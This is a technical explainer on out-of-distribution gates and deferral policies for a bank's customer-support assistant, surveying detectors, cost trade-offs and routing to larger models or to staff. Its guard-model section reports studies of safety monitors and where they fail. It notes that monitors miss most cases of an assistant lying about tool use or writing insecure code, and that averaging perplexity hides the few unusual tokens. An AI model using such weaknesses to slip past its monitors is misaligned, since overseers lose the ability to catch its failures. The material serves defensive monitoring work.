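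To set up the detector, its developers computed each token's average probability after harmful queries and after benign ones, and kept the 500 tokens with the largest difference. For a new message, the detector reads the probabilities of those tokens, scales them to sum to one, and computes the mean distance to the five nearest stored queries. It blocks the message if this distance is below a threshold that includes 90% of the stored queries.

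This changes which prompts count as similar. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is likely to begin its replies to a question about making a bomb and one about making bread very differently, even if a sentence encoder places the two questions close together. The paper reports that harmful queries form a tight cluster in this space while benign ones vary widely. *Trust The Typical* assumes nearly the opposite, that safe prompts are concentrated and attacks fall outside. Both can be right because the sentence encoder's space mostly reflects what a message is about, while this one reflects how the model is likely to respond.

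The developers tested the detector on harmful requests, ordinary questions and five jailbreak methods. None of the stored queries came from these sources. On all six models in the jailbreak test, the detector allowed the fewest harmful answers of the defences compared, or close to the fewest. It also refused few harmless questions, whereas two other defences made Llama-2-7B refuse 372 and 393 of 500 exam questions. Without any defence, Llama-2-7B refused one.

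These results measure the detector and the model together. Some of the models would have refused many of the harmful requests anyway, so the figures do not show how many the detector caught by itself. The detector also relies on the model's safety training, and kinds of harm the model has not learned to refuse will probably not resemble the stored queries. For the same reason, the detector is unlikely to stop gibberish or a request for mortgage advice, which most models are not trained to refuse.

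The bank would need the probabilities of all 500 tokens, but many commercial services return only the few most likely. Also, the threshold comes from harmful queries, so it does not limit the share of valid queries that the detector blocks. The bank would have to measure that share on its own calibration set.

### Using the start of the reply

BankHelper may be unable to answer a question that looks familiar, such as "Why did my card payment fail yesterday?" The model's reply may show this, for example by starting with "I'm sorry, I can't see your transactions." *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector that uses both the prompt and the reply.

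The operator names a category to detect, such as "impossible to answer". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that do not, and the assistant's model answers them all. PROOD joins the embeddings of each prompt and its reply into one vector, then fits one Gaussian to the vectors from the category and another to the rest. To limit the number of parameters, it ignores most correlations between the vector's entries.

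When a real message arrives, the detector compares how well the two Gaussians fit the prompt and the reply so far. It repeats this after every new token and stops once the estimated probability that the message fits the category is above 99% or below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it accepts the message.

One test mixed 300 ordinary instructions with 560 prompts that needed unavailable tools or current information, such as a question about today's weather. PROOD had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.788 for a detector based on cosine distance. On the harmful requests in AdvBench, the AUROCs were 0.979 and 0.801.

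The comparison does not show how much the reply contributes, because the two detectors differ in both their input and their scoring rule. Some baseline results are also impossible as printed. For the cosine detector on AdvBench, Tint reports a 9.7% false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Any detector with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.903, or about 0.86, but the table lists 0.801. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so PROOD's margin over the simpler method is uncertain.

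The method also works only if the reply shows some sign of the problem. If the model confidently invents a reason for the failed payment, its reply may look just like a normal answer. The system has to generate up to 20 tokens, and embed them repeatedly, before it can decide. Until the check has finished, it must hold the text back from the customer, and an assistant that can use tools must not act.

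### Adding an OOD score to a guard model

A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled conversations to recognise unsafe ones. It can miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data, which an OOD score might catch. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models combined with OOD scores in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

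The training data of commercial guard models already covers most known kinds of failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, and lying to the user about tool use. They then added a weighted OOD score to the guard model's score, using the largest weight that did not reduce detection of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

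The table gives results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili, a language absent from the detectors' training data.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught (average) | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
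|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

An OOD score helped, most of all with jailbreaks, but more than half of the unfamiliar failures still went undetected. Every monitor in the table caught fewer than 10% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about tools or wrote insecure code. Perplexity does badly on the lies about tools because only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, and averaging over all the tokens hides them.

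The gain also varied with the underlying model. Across six models from two families, adding both scores raised average detection by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. With both scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model caught 36.7% of failures, slightly more than the 36.0% caught by a 32-billion-parameter one without them. So for some operators, adding an OOD score could be cheaper than using a larger guard model. The main comparison did not include the kNN distance, and the monitors scored whole conversations, including the assistant's replies, so the gain may differ in size for a gate on incoming messages.

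The Swahili result shows that a threshold can fail badly on a harmless change in traffic. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations but nearly all of those translated into Swahili. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance, the share of translated conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average detection of unfamiliar failures stayed at 44.8%. A bank that starts serving customers in a new language could therefore avoid most of the false deferrals by adding a small number of reviewed queries in that language to the fitting data before launch.

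### What each variant needs

The table compares the detectors with the plain gate. Where no test measured how a detector handles new kinds of attack, the last column gives an inference from its design.

| Detector | Labels needed | Access to the language model | Work per message | New kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kNN | None beyond a set of ID texts | None | One encoder pass and a search | Catches those far from ID texts |
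| Trust The Typical | None beyond a set of safe texts | None | Three encoder passes and searches, plus a batch for two statistics | Catches groups of similar attacks well, lone ones less well |
| kNNGuard | About 50 safe and unsafe prompts | Internal activations (any open model will do) | One model pass, one encoder pass and searches | May miss those unlike its unsafe examples |
| Dark-knowledge detector | A few hundred harmful and benign queries | First-token probabilities | One model pass and a search | Catches new wording if the model still reacts as it does to known harm |
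| PROOD | A category name and 400 generated examples | The text of the reply | Up to 20 reply tokens, with repeated embedding | Catches only the categories the operator has named |
| Guard model with an OOD score | Tens of thousands of labelled conversations | None to the assistant's model, but full access to the guard model | One guard-model pass, plus another model pass for perplexity | Catches somewhat more than the guard model alone |

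All of these variants still need a clean set of past queries. A bank with labelled examples could also use a linear classifier like Li and colleagues'.

A bank that adds a second or third check should calibrate the checks together. If three checks each have a 5% false deferral rate and their alarms are independent, a gate that defers a message on any alarm will defer about 14% of valid queries. To avoid this, the bank can use one set of ID queries to convert each score to a p-value, and take the smallest of the three for each message. It can then use a second set of ID queries to find the cut-off that defers 5% of them. This gives each check a stricter alarm threshold, so adding a check that rarely catches anything the others miss will lower the gate's overall detection rate.

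## The trade-off between deferring and answering

With a lower threshold, the gate catches more OOD messages but also defers more valid ones. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how common OOD messages are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and what happens to deferred messages.

### How many messages the gate defers

Let p be the share of all messages that are OOD, a the false deferral rate and b the detection rate. Valid messages make up 1 − p of the traffic, and the gate defers a share a of them. It also defers a share b of the OOD messages. The deferral rate is therefore

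(1 − p)a + pb,

and the share of deferred messages that really are OOD is

pb / [(1 − p)a + pb].

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 2,000 are OOD. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration distances, the gate defers 5% of the 98,000 valid messages, or 4,900. If it also defers 90% of the OOD messages, or 1,800, the total deferred is 6,700, of which 27% are OOD, and 200 OOD messages get through. At the 99th percentile, the gate defers only 980 valid messages. If its detection rate falls to 70%, it defers 1,400 OOD messages and lets 600 through. The total deferred is then 2,380, of which 59% are OOD.

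The table keeps these invented error rates and changes only the OOD share.

| OOD share | Threshold | Deferred per day | Share of deferrals that are OOD | OOD messages let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95th percentile | 5,085 | 2% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 99th percentile | 1,069 | 7% | 30 |
| 2% | 95th percentile | 6,700 | 27% | 200 |
| 2% | 99th percentile | 2,380 | 59% | 600 |
| 10% | 95th percentile | 13,500 | 67% | 1,000 |
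| 10% | 99th percentile | 7,900 | 89% | 3,000 |

If OOD messages are rare, staff who read the deferrals will see mostly valid queries, even with a good detector. The bank can estimate p by labelling a random sample of its traffic, but the estimate will be rough. If 20 messages in a sample of 1,000 are OOD, the true share could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%.

A detection rate of 90% is realistic only for messages that have little to do with banking. For unsupported banking intents, Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score detected 9% of messages when the target false-deferral rate was 5%. If all 2,000 OOD messages had unsupported banking intents, the gate would defer 180 of them along with 4,900 valid messages, so fewer than 4% of the deferrals would be OOD, compared with 2% if messages were deferred at random.

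### Which threshold costs less

Let f be the cost of a needless deferral and m the cost of a missed OOD message. With an OOD share of 2%, the daily cost is 4,900f + 200m at the 95th percentile and 980f + 600m at the 99th. The two are equal when m is 9.8 times f. If a miss costs more than that, the 95th percentile is cheaper. For any two thresholds, where the first is the lower one, the break-even ratio is

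m/f = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₂) / [p(b₁ − b₂)].

If 0.1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, a miss would have to be about 200 times as harmful as a needless deferral to justify the lower threshold. If 10% are, it would only have to be 1.8 times as harmful.

Suppose a needless deferral costs $2 in staff time and customer patience.

| Average cost of a miss | No gate | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
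| $10 | $20,000 a day | $11,800 a day | $7,960 a day |
| $50 | $100,000 a day | $19,800 a day | $31,960 a day |

These figures exclude the cost of handling the OOD messages that the gate correctly defers. If each of those also costs $2 to handle, the break-even ratio rises from 9.8 to 10.8.

Using the average cost of a miss can also lead the bank to choose the wrong threshold. Answering a stray question about the weather costs the bank almost nothing, while a successful injection could cost thousands of dollars. If lowering the threshold mainly catches more weather questions, it may not be worth the extra deferrals, even if it seems worthwhile when every miss is assigned the average cost. The bank should estimate the share, detection rate and cost of a miss separately for each kind of OOD message, then add up the expected costs.

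### The reject option

Statisticians call a classifier's freedom to withhold an answer the reject option. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's approach as minimising the expected loss when both errors and rejections have a cost. The resulting rule rejects an input when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a wrong answer costs $50 and a deferral costs $2, the system should answer only when the probability of an error is below 4%.

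El-Yaniv and Wiener describe such a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the average loss on those it answers. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions and gets four of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. (Coverage here is a share of all inputs, whereas ID coverage is a share of valid inputs only.) A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the system answers a larger share of inputs, starting with those its score ranks as most trustworthy. If the score carries no information about errors, the curve is flat. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that in some cases, even with simple linear classifiers and noise-free data, a system can guarantee zero risk only by rejecting practically every input.

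The curve measures how well a gate prevents mistakes, while the detection rate measures how well it catches OOD messages. If the gate lets through an OOD message and the assistant answers it well, that counts as a miss in the detection rate but does not raise the risk.

### Distance as a predictor of error

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a system to withhold an answer, ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as rejecting an input in a region where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection as rejecting one in a region with little or no training data. A distance gate measures only novelty. The question "Will I pay a fee if I use my card abroad on Sunday?" may lie close to dozens of stored queries, but the assistant may well get it wrong because the answer could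 depend on the card, the country and the currency. By contrast, a question in heavy slang about activating a card is unfamiliar but easy to answer.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* measures how closely a model's error rate is related to its inputs' distance from the training data. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect security flaws in code. Half of the 1,690 test examples had a flaw and the other half were repaired versions of the same code, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the researchers sorted the examples by this distance and divided them into ten equal groups, accuracy was 83.4% in the closest group and 47.9% in the farthest.

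The paper also gives the accuracy for the closest three groups and the farthest four, which is enough to sketch a risk-coverage curve.

| Examples answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|
| All | 38.6% |
| Closest 60% | about 33% |
| Closest 30% | 28.4% |
| Closest 10% | 16.6% |

Rejecting the farthest 40% of examples would therefore reduce the error rate by only about five percentage points. Most of the benefit is confined to the closest examples, since accuracy averages only about 66% in the second and third groups. Distance had an AUROC of 0.593 for detecting errors, so a wrongly classified example was farther away than a correctly classified one in only 59% of pairs.

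The model handled some kinds of code worse than the kind farthest from its training data. That kind, code with flaws disclosed in 2024, had an average distance of 0.705, and accuracy on it was 57.4%. Code from software projects absent from the training data was closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy on it was only 51.7%. The paper concludes that a large distance is necessary for severe failure but does not guarantee it. The claim that it is necessary seems too strong, because accuracy was only 54.2% on "use after free" flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, although their average distance was a moderate 0.566 and the training data had plenty of examples. The paper suggests that short extracts of code rarely show enough to identify this kind of flaw.

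The model's errors also depended on which neighbours an example had. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of the repaired examples farthest from flawed training code and 58.8% of those closest to it. A bank could apply this by recording which past replies staff judged to be wrong and treating a message with suspicion if its nearest neighbours received such replies.

A support assistant probably makes far fewer mistakes than this model did on a deliberately hard task, so its curve could look quite different. The bank can plot the assistant's curve by grading its replies to a few hundred messages at different distances.

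### Combining distance with the model's confidence

The obvious signal to combine with distance is the model's confidence in its answer, which can reflect ambiguity. In the same study, a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had an accuracy of 68.0% in the closest group and 53.9% in the farthest, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so confidence alone would have given little sign of the decline. Distance also predicted this model's errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.556.

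The trade-off depends heavily on how the system measures confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several methods on 10,705 answers from a small language model, of which 81% were correct. Nearly all of the questions came with a passage containing the answer. When the model rated its own certainty, its scores were close to the true accuracy on average, but they took only eight distinct values and separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors had an AUROC of about 0.88. With its cut-off at 0.5, it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. At that cut-off, the system would answer about 65% of questions with a 5% error rate, instead of all of them with a 19% error rate. For models whose internal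 vectors are unavailable, classifiers trained on embeddings of the passage, question and answer had an AUROC of 0.80. All of these classifiers need graded answers for training, and in the study they transferred only modestly to new datasets.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a rule that combines the two signals by cost. Its proofs include a case in which a rule based on confidence alone accepts every input although the best rule would reject them all. Let s be the model's confidence and r the ratio of the density of ID inputs to the density of OOD inputs at the message's position. The rule defers the message when

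(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − s) + c_out/r > c_in,

where c_in is the cost of deferring a valid message, c_out is the cost of answering an OOD one, and what remains of 1 is the cost of answering a valid message wrongly. The table uses 0.1 for c_in and 0.3 for c_out.

| Message | s | r | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 0.95 | 100 | 0.033 | Answer |
| Familiar but hard | 0.75 | 100 | 0.153 | Defer |
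| Unfamiliar, with a confident answer | 0.95 | 2 | 0.180 | Defer |

The bank will have difficulty estimating r because the kNN distance gives a rough estimate of the density of in-distribution messages, but the density of out-of-distribution messages is unknown without examples of them.

Ranks avoid this problem. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes a score that converts distance and uncertainty to ranks between 0 and 1 and mixes them as

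(1 − α)·(distance rank) + α·(uncertainty rank),

with α chosen on validation data. In the full method, this mix applies only to inputs outside the ID region, and uncertainty alone ranks the rest. However, an average lets high confidence cancel a large distance. With α at 0.5, a message that is farther away than 99% of calibration queries but has a more confident answer than 95% of them scores 0.52, which looks typical. A model that confidently invents an answer to a strange question would produce just this pattern. It is safer for the bank to defer a message if either score is too high, with the two thresholds calibrated together.

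The gate can measure distance before the model starts writing, but most confidence scores need a finished answer. The system can therefore stop unfamiliar messages first, generate replies to the rest, and hold back those with low confidence scores.

### Passing messages to a stronger model

A stronger model improves the outcome only if it succeeds where the first model fails. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss for each choice as the cost of running the models plus a penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the second model costs an extra c, passing on a message is worthwhile when

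λ·[P(first model wrong) − P(second model wrong)] > c.

A high probability that the first model is wrong is not enough if the second is likely to be wrong too.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this with 250 school mathematics problems and two versions of the open model Gemma 3, one about twelve times the size of the other. The small model solved 37.2% of the problems and the large one 48.4%. Both models solved the same 28.4% of the problems, only the large one solved another 20%, only the small one solved another 8.8%, and neither solved the remaining 42.8%.

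The main signal was how much the small model's answers differed in meaning when it answered the same problem ten times. This score predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether the large model would fix them with an AUROC of only 0.734. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest scores gave an accuracy of 52.8%, better than the large model alone, because the small model correctly answered some problems that the large one would have got wrong. But generating ten answers per problem made the system about 39% more expensive than using the large model alone. With five answers, the system was slightly cheaper than the large model and reached 52.0% accuracy.

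Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a signal that resembles a kNN gate and needs much less computation. They stored 150 problems with a record of which model had solved each, then used the records of a new problem's nearest neighbours to make predictions. The AUROC was 0.607 for predicting the small model's mistakes and 0.570 for predicting whether escalation would help. The same method had predicted the large model's success on a set of artificial sums with an AUROC of 0.908, but this fell to 0.518 on the school word problems. Sums that look alike are about equally hard, because the number of digits and operations determines the difficulty, whereas similar-looking word problems can need very different amounts of reasoning. Customer queries are probably more like the word problems.

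In two of their runs, Pishehvar and colleagues accidentally built the store with one encoder and embedded new questions with another. The average similarity to the nearest neighbours fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, and in the worse case the AUROC was below chance. They noticed the mistake only because the similarities were so low, and they added an automatic warning. In a kNN gate, similarities this low correspond to distances of about 1.4. With the old threshold, the gate would defer every message, and the bank would notice at once. If the bank had also recalibrated the threshold with the wrong encoder, the gate would defer about 5% of messages, as expected, but would choose them almost at random. The bank should therefore check the typical distance as well as the deferral rate.

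Deferring to a larger model doesn't help when that model also lacks the information needed to answer. Pishehvar and colleagues found that, for this reason, both models were wrong 72% of the time on questions about obscure facts. Similarly, a larger model can't explain a failed card payment unless it has access to the account. A larger model can also be less accurate. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small specialised model was 92.7% accurate on 1,218 test prompts, compared with 87.5% for the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B.

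Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit the rate of routing failures, which are cases where the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right. A simple classifier predicts from a query's embedding whether the cheap model is safe to use. The method then uses labelled calibration queries to find the lowest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the failure rate is within the limit. The limit should hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. The kNN gate's guarantee limits how many valid messages it defers, while Uddin and Bauer's limits how often the cheap model makes an avoidable error, so it needs graded answers from both models.

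Uddin and Bauer tested the method on Mixtral 8x7B and an early version of GPT-4, both now old. On school mathematics, with a 30% limit on the failure rate among queries kept on the cheap model, the gate kept 37% of queries, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold tuned on validation data without the confidence bound kept 60%, but 31.7% of those failed, which exceeded the limit. On general knowledge questions, with a 20% limit, the gate kept 90% and 19.1% of those failed. The cheap model would have failed on about 35% and 22% of all queries respectively, so the gate reduced the failure rates only modestly. Its AUROCs were 0.578 and 0.678, which suggests that a question's embedding is a weak predictor of whether the cheap model can answer it. The threshold search also assumes that failures become rarer as the threshold rises, which Uddin and Bauer checked on their data but did not prove.

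A bank would want a much stricter limit. To certify a 5% limit with this bound, it would need at least 45 graded queries above the threshold, even if none of them failed.

Before building a router, the bank should find out how well a single good model would perform. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) trained safety routers on some categories of request and tested them on others. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of models and test categories, the router sent every request to the one model a developer would have picked using the training data.

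### A language model as a second check

A second model can check whether the gate was right to defer a message, rather than answer the message itself. Zaera, Popa and colleagues built such a system for a commercial dialogue service, described in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025). A small classifier assigns each message an intent, and a version of Gulati and colleagues' NNK-Means score measures how unfamiliar the message is. If the score is above a threshold, the open model Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of the three most likely intents and either picks one or labels the message out of scope. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on only five examples per intent, and paired the same examples with lists of wrong intents to teach it to recognise out-of-scope messages.

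One study tested three thresholds on messages from three live chatbots, for a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online game. The language model received 70% to 84% of the out-of-scope messages at the highest threshold, which sent the fewest messages on, and 96% to 98% at the lowest. Of the valid messages that the classifier misread, it received 40% to 65% at the highest threshold and 87% to 97% at the lowest, so on this data a message's unfamiliarity was a fairly good guide to whether the classifier would misread it. The average F1 score rose from 0.722 at the highest threshold to 0.761 at the lowest. Sending every message to the language model gave 0.757, so the lowest threshold saved computation without lowering the F1 score.

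The second model has to be good at this task. On the company's own data, the F1 score stayed at about 0.85 at every threshold when the second model was fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, the score fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as more messages reached the second model.

A second check could make the lower threshold practical for the bank. Suppose the check releases 80% of the 4,900 needless deferrals and wrongly releases 10% of the 1,800 correct ones. Staff would then receive 2,600 messages a day, 62% of them OOD, and 380 OOD messages would get through in total. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile instead would give staff a similar load of 2,380 messages but let 600 OOD messages through.

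### Passing messages to a person

Trained staff can handle the widest range of messages, including those that need access to an account, but only when someone is free. At three minutes each, 6,700 deferrals a day take 335 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts, while 2,380 take about 15 shifts. If the bank has 20 people to review deferrals, they can get through 3,200 messages a day. With the threshold at the 95th percentile and no second check, the backlog would grow by 3,500 messages a day.

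Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold for deferring a message should change with the length of the queue. Their model includes a penalty for each wrong answer, each expert review and each period that a message spends waiting. The best rule is to defer a message when the expected penalty for answering it exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra waiting that deferring it causes, including for later messages.

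Suppose a specialist has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any given minute, and each waiting message costs $0.10 a minute. If nothing else arrives, clearing a queue of B messages costs 0.10 × B(B + 1)/(2 × 0.5) dollars on average. Adding one message to a queue of five therefore costs $1.20 in waiting, and adding one to a queue of 50 costs $10.20. If a review costs $2 and a wrong answer $50, the system should defer a message when its chance of a wrong answer is above 6.4% with five messages in the queue, or above 24.4% with 50. A message with a 10% chance of a wrong answer should therefore be deferred when the queue has five messages, but not when it has 50.

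The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it learns the right answer only for the messages it defers. If it initially overestimates the model's reliability on some kind of message, it will keep answering those messages and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose avoids this by assuming low reliability until enough reviews show otherwise. A bank can get similar protection by having staff check a small random sample of the assistant's answers. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

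### Clarifying questions and refusals

A clarifying question uses almost none of the bank's resources and requires a valid customer to send only one more message. It suits vague or badly typed messages because the reply can supply what was missing. For example, "Card" is easy to handle once the customer chooses between a lost card and a new one. The question has to offer something specific, since "Please rephrase your question" doesn't tell a customer whose wording was already clear what to change. A clarifying question helps little when the request is clear but the assistant doesn't support it, and it gives an attacker another attempt.

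Refusal is the cheapest way to handle a deferred message, but the worst for a customer with a valid query. If the bank refused everything it deferred at the 95th percentile, 73% of the refusals would go to people with valid queries. The bank could refuse only messages that a second check confirms are out of scope, and tell those customers where else to go. Zaera and colleagues also suggest treating deferrals as a reason to extend what the system covers. If hundreds of customers a week ask about mortgages, adding an approved answer may be worth more than improving the gate.

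### Whose messages the gate defers

Even with an overall false deferral rate of 5%, the gate might defer 40% of the valid messages in a rare regional dialect and 3.9% of the rest. If deferrals were independent, a dialect speaker would have a 92% chance of at least one deferral in a five-message conversation, compared with 18% for other customers. Uddin and Bauer warn that their guarantee has the same problem, since failures can exceed the limit for one kind of query while the overall rate stays within it.

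The system may also defer requests that are valid but rare. A customer who writes to report a death in the family or to ask about managing a parent's account may send a long message unlike any stored query. A person should probably handle that message anyway, so deferring it does little harm if someone replies quickly, but a lot if the customer gets a standard refusal or waits behind 3,500 other messages.

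For each language, dialect and type of need that it can identify, the bank should measure the false deferral rate, the waiting time and the share of problems solved. If a group fares badly, the bank can add reviewed examples of that group's messages to the reference set. Until the results improve, it can send that group's deferrals to a person first.
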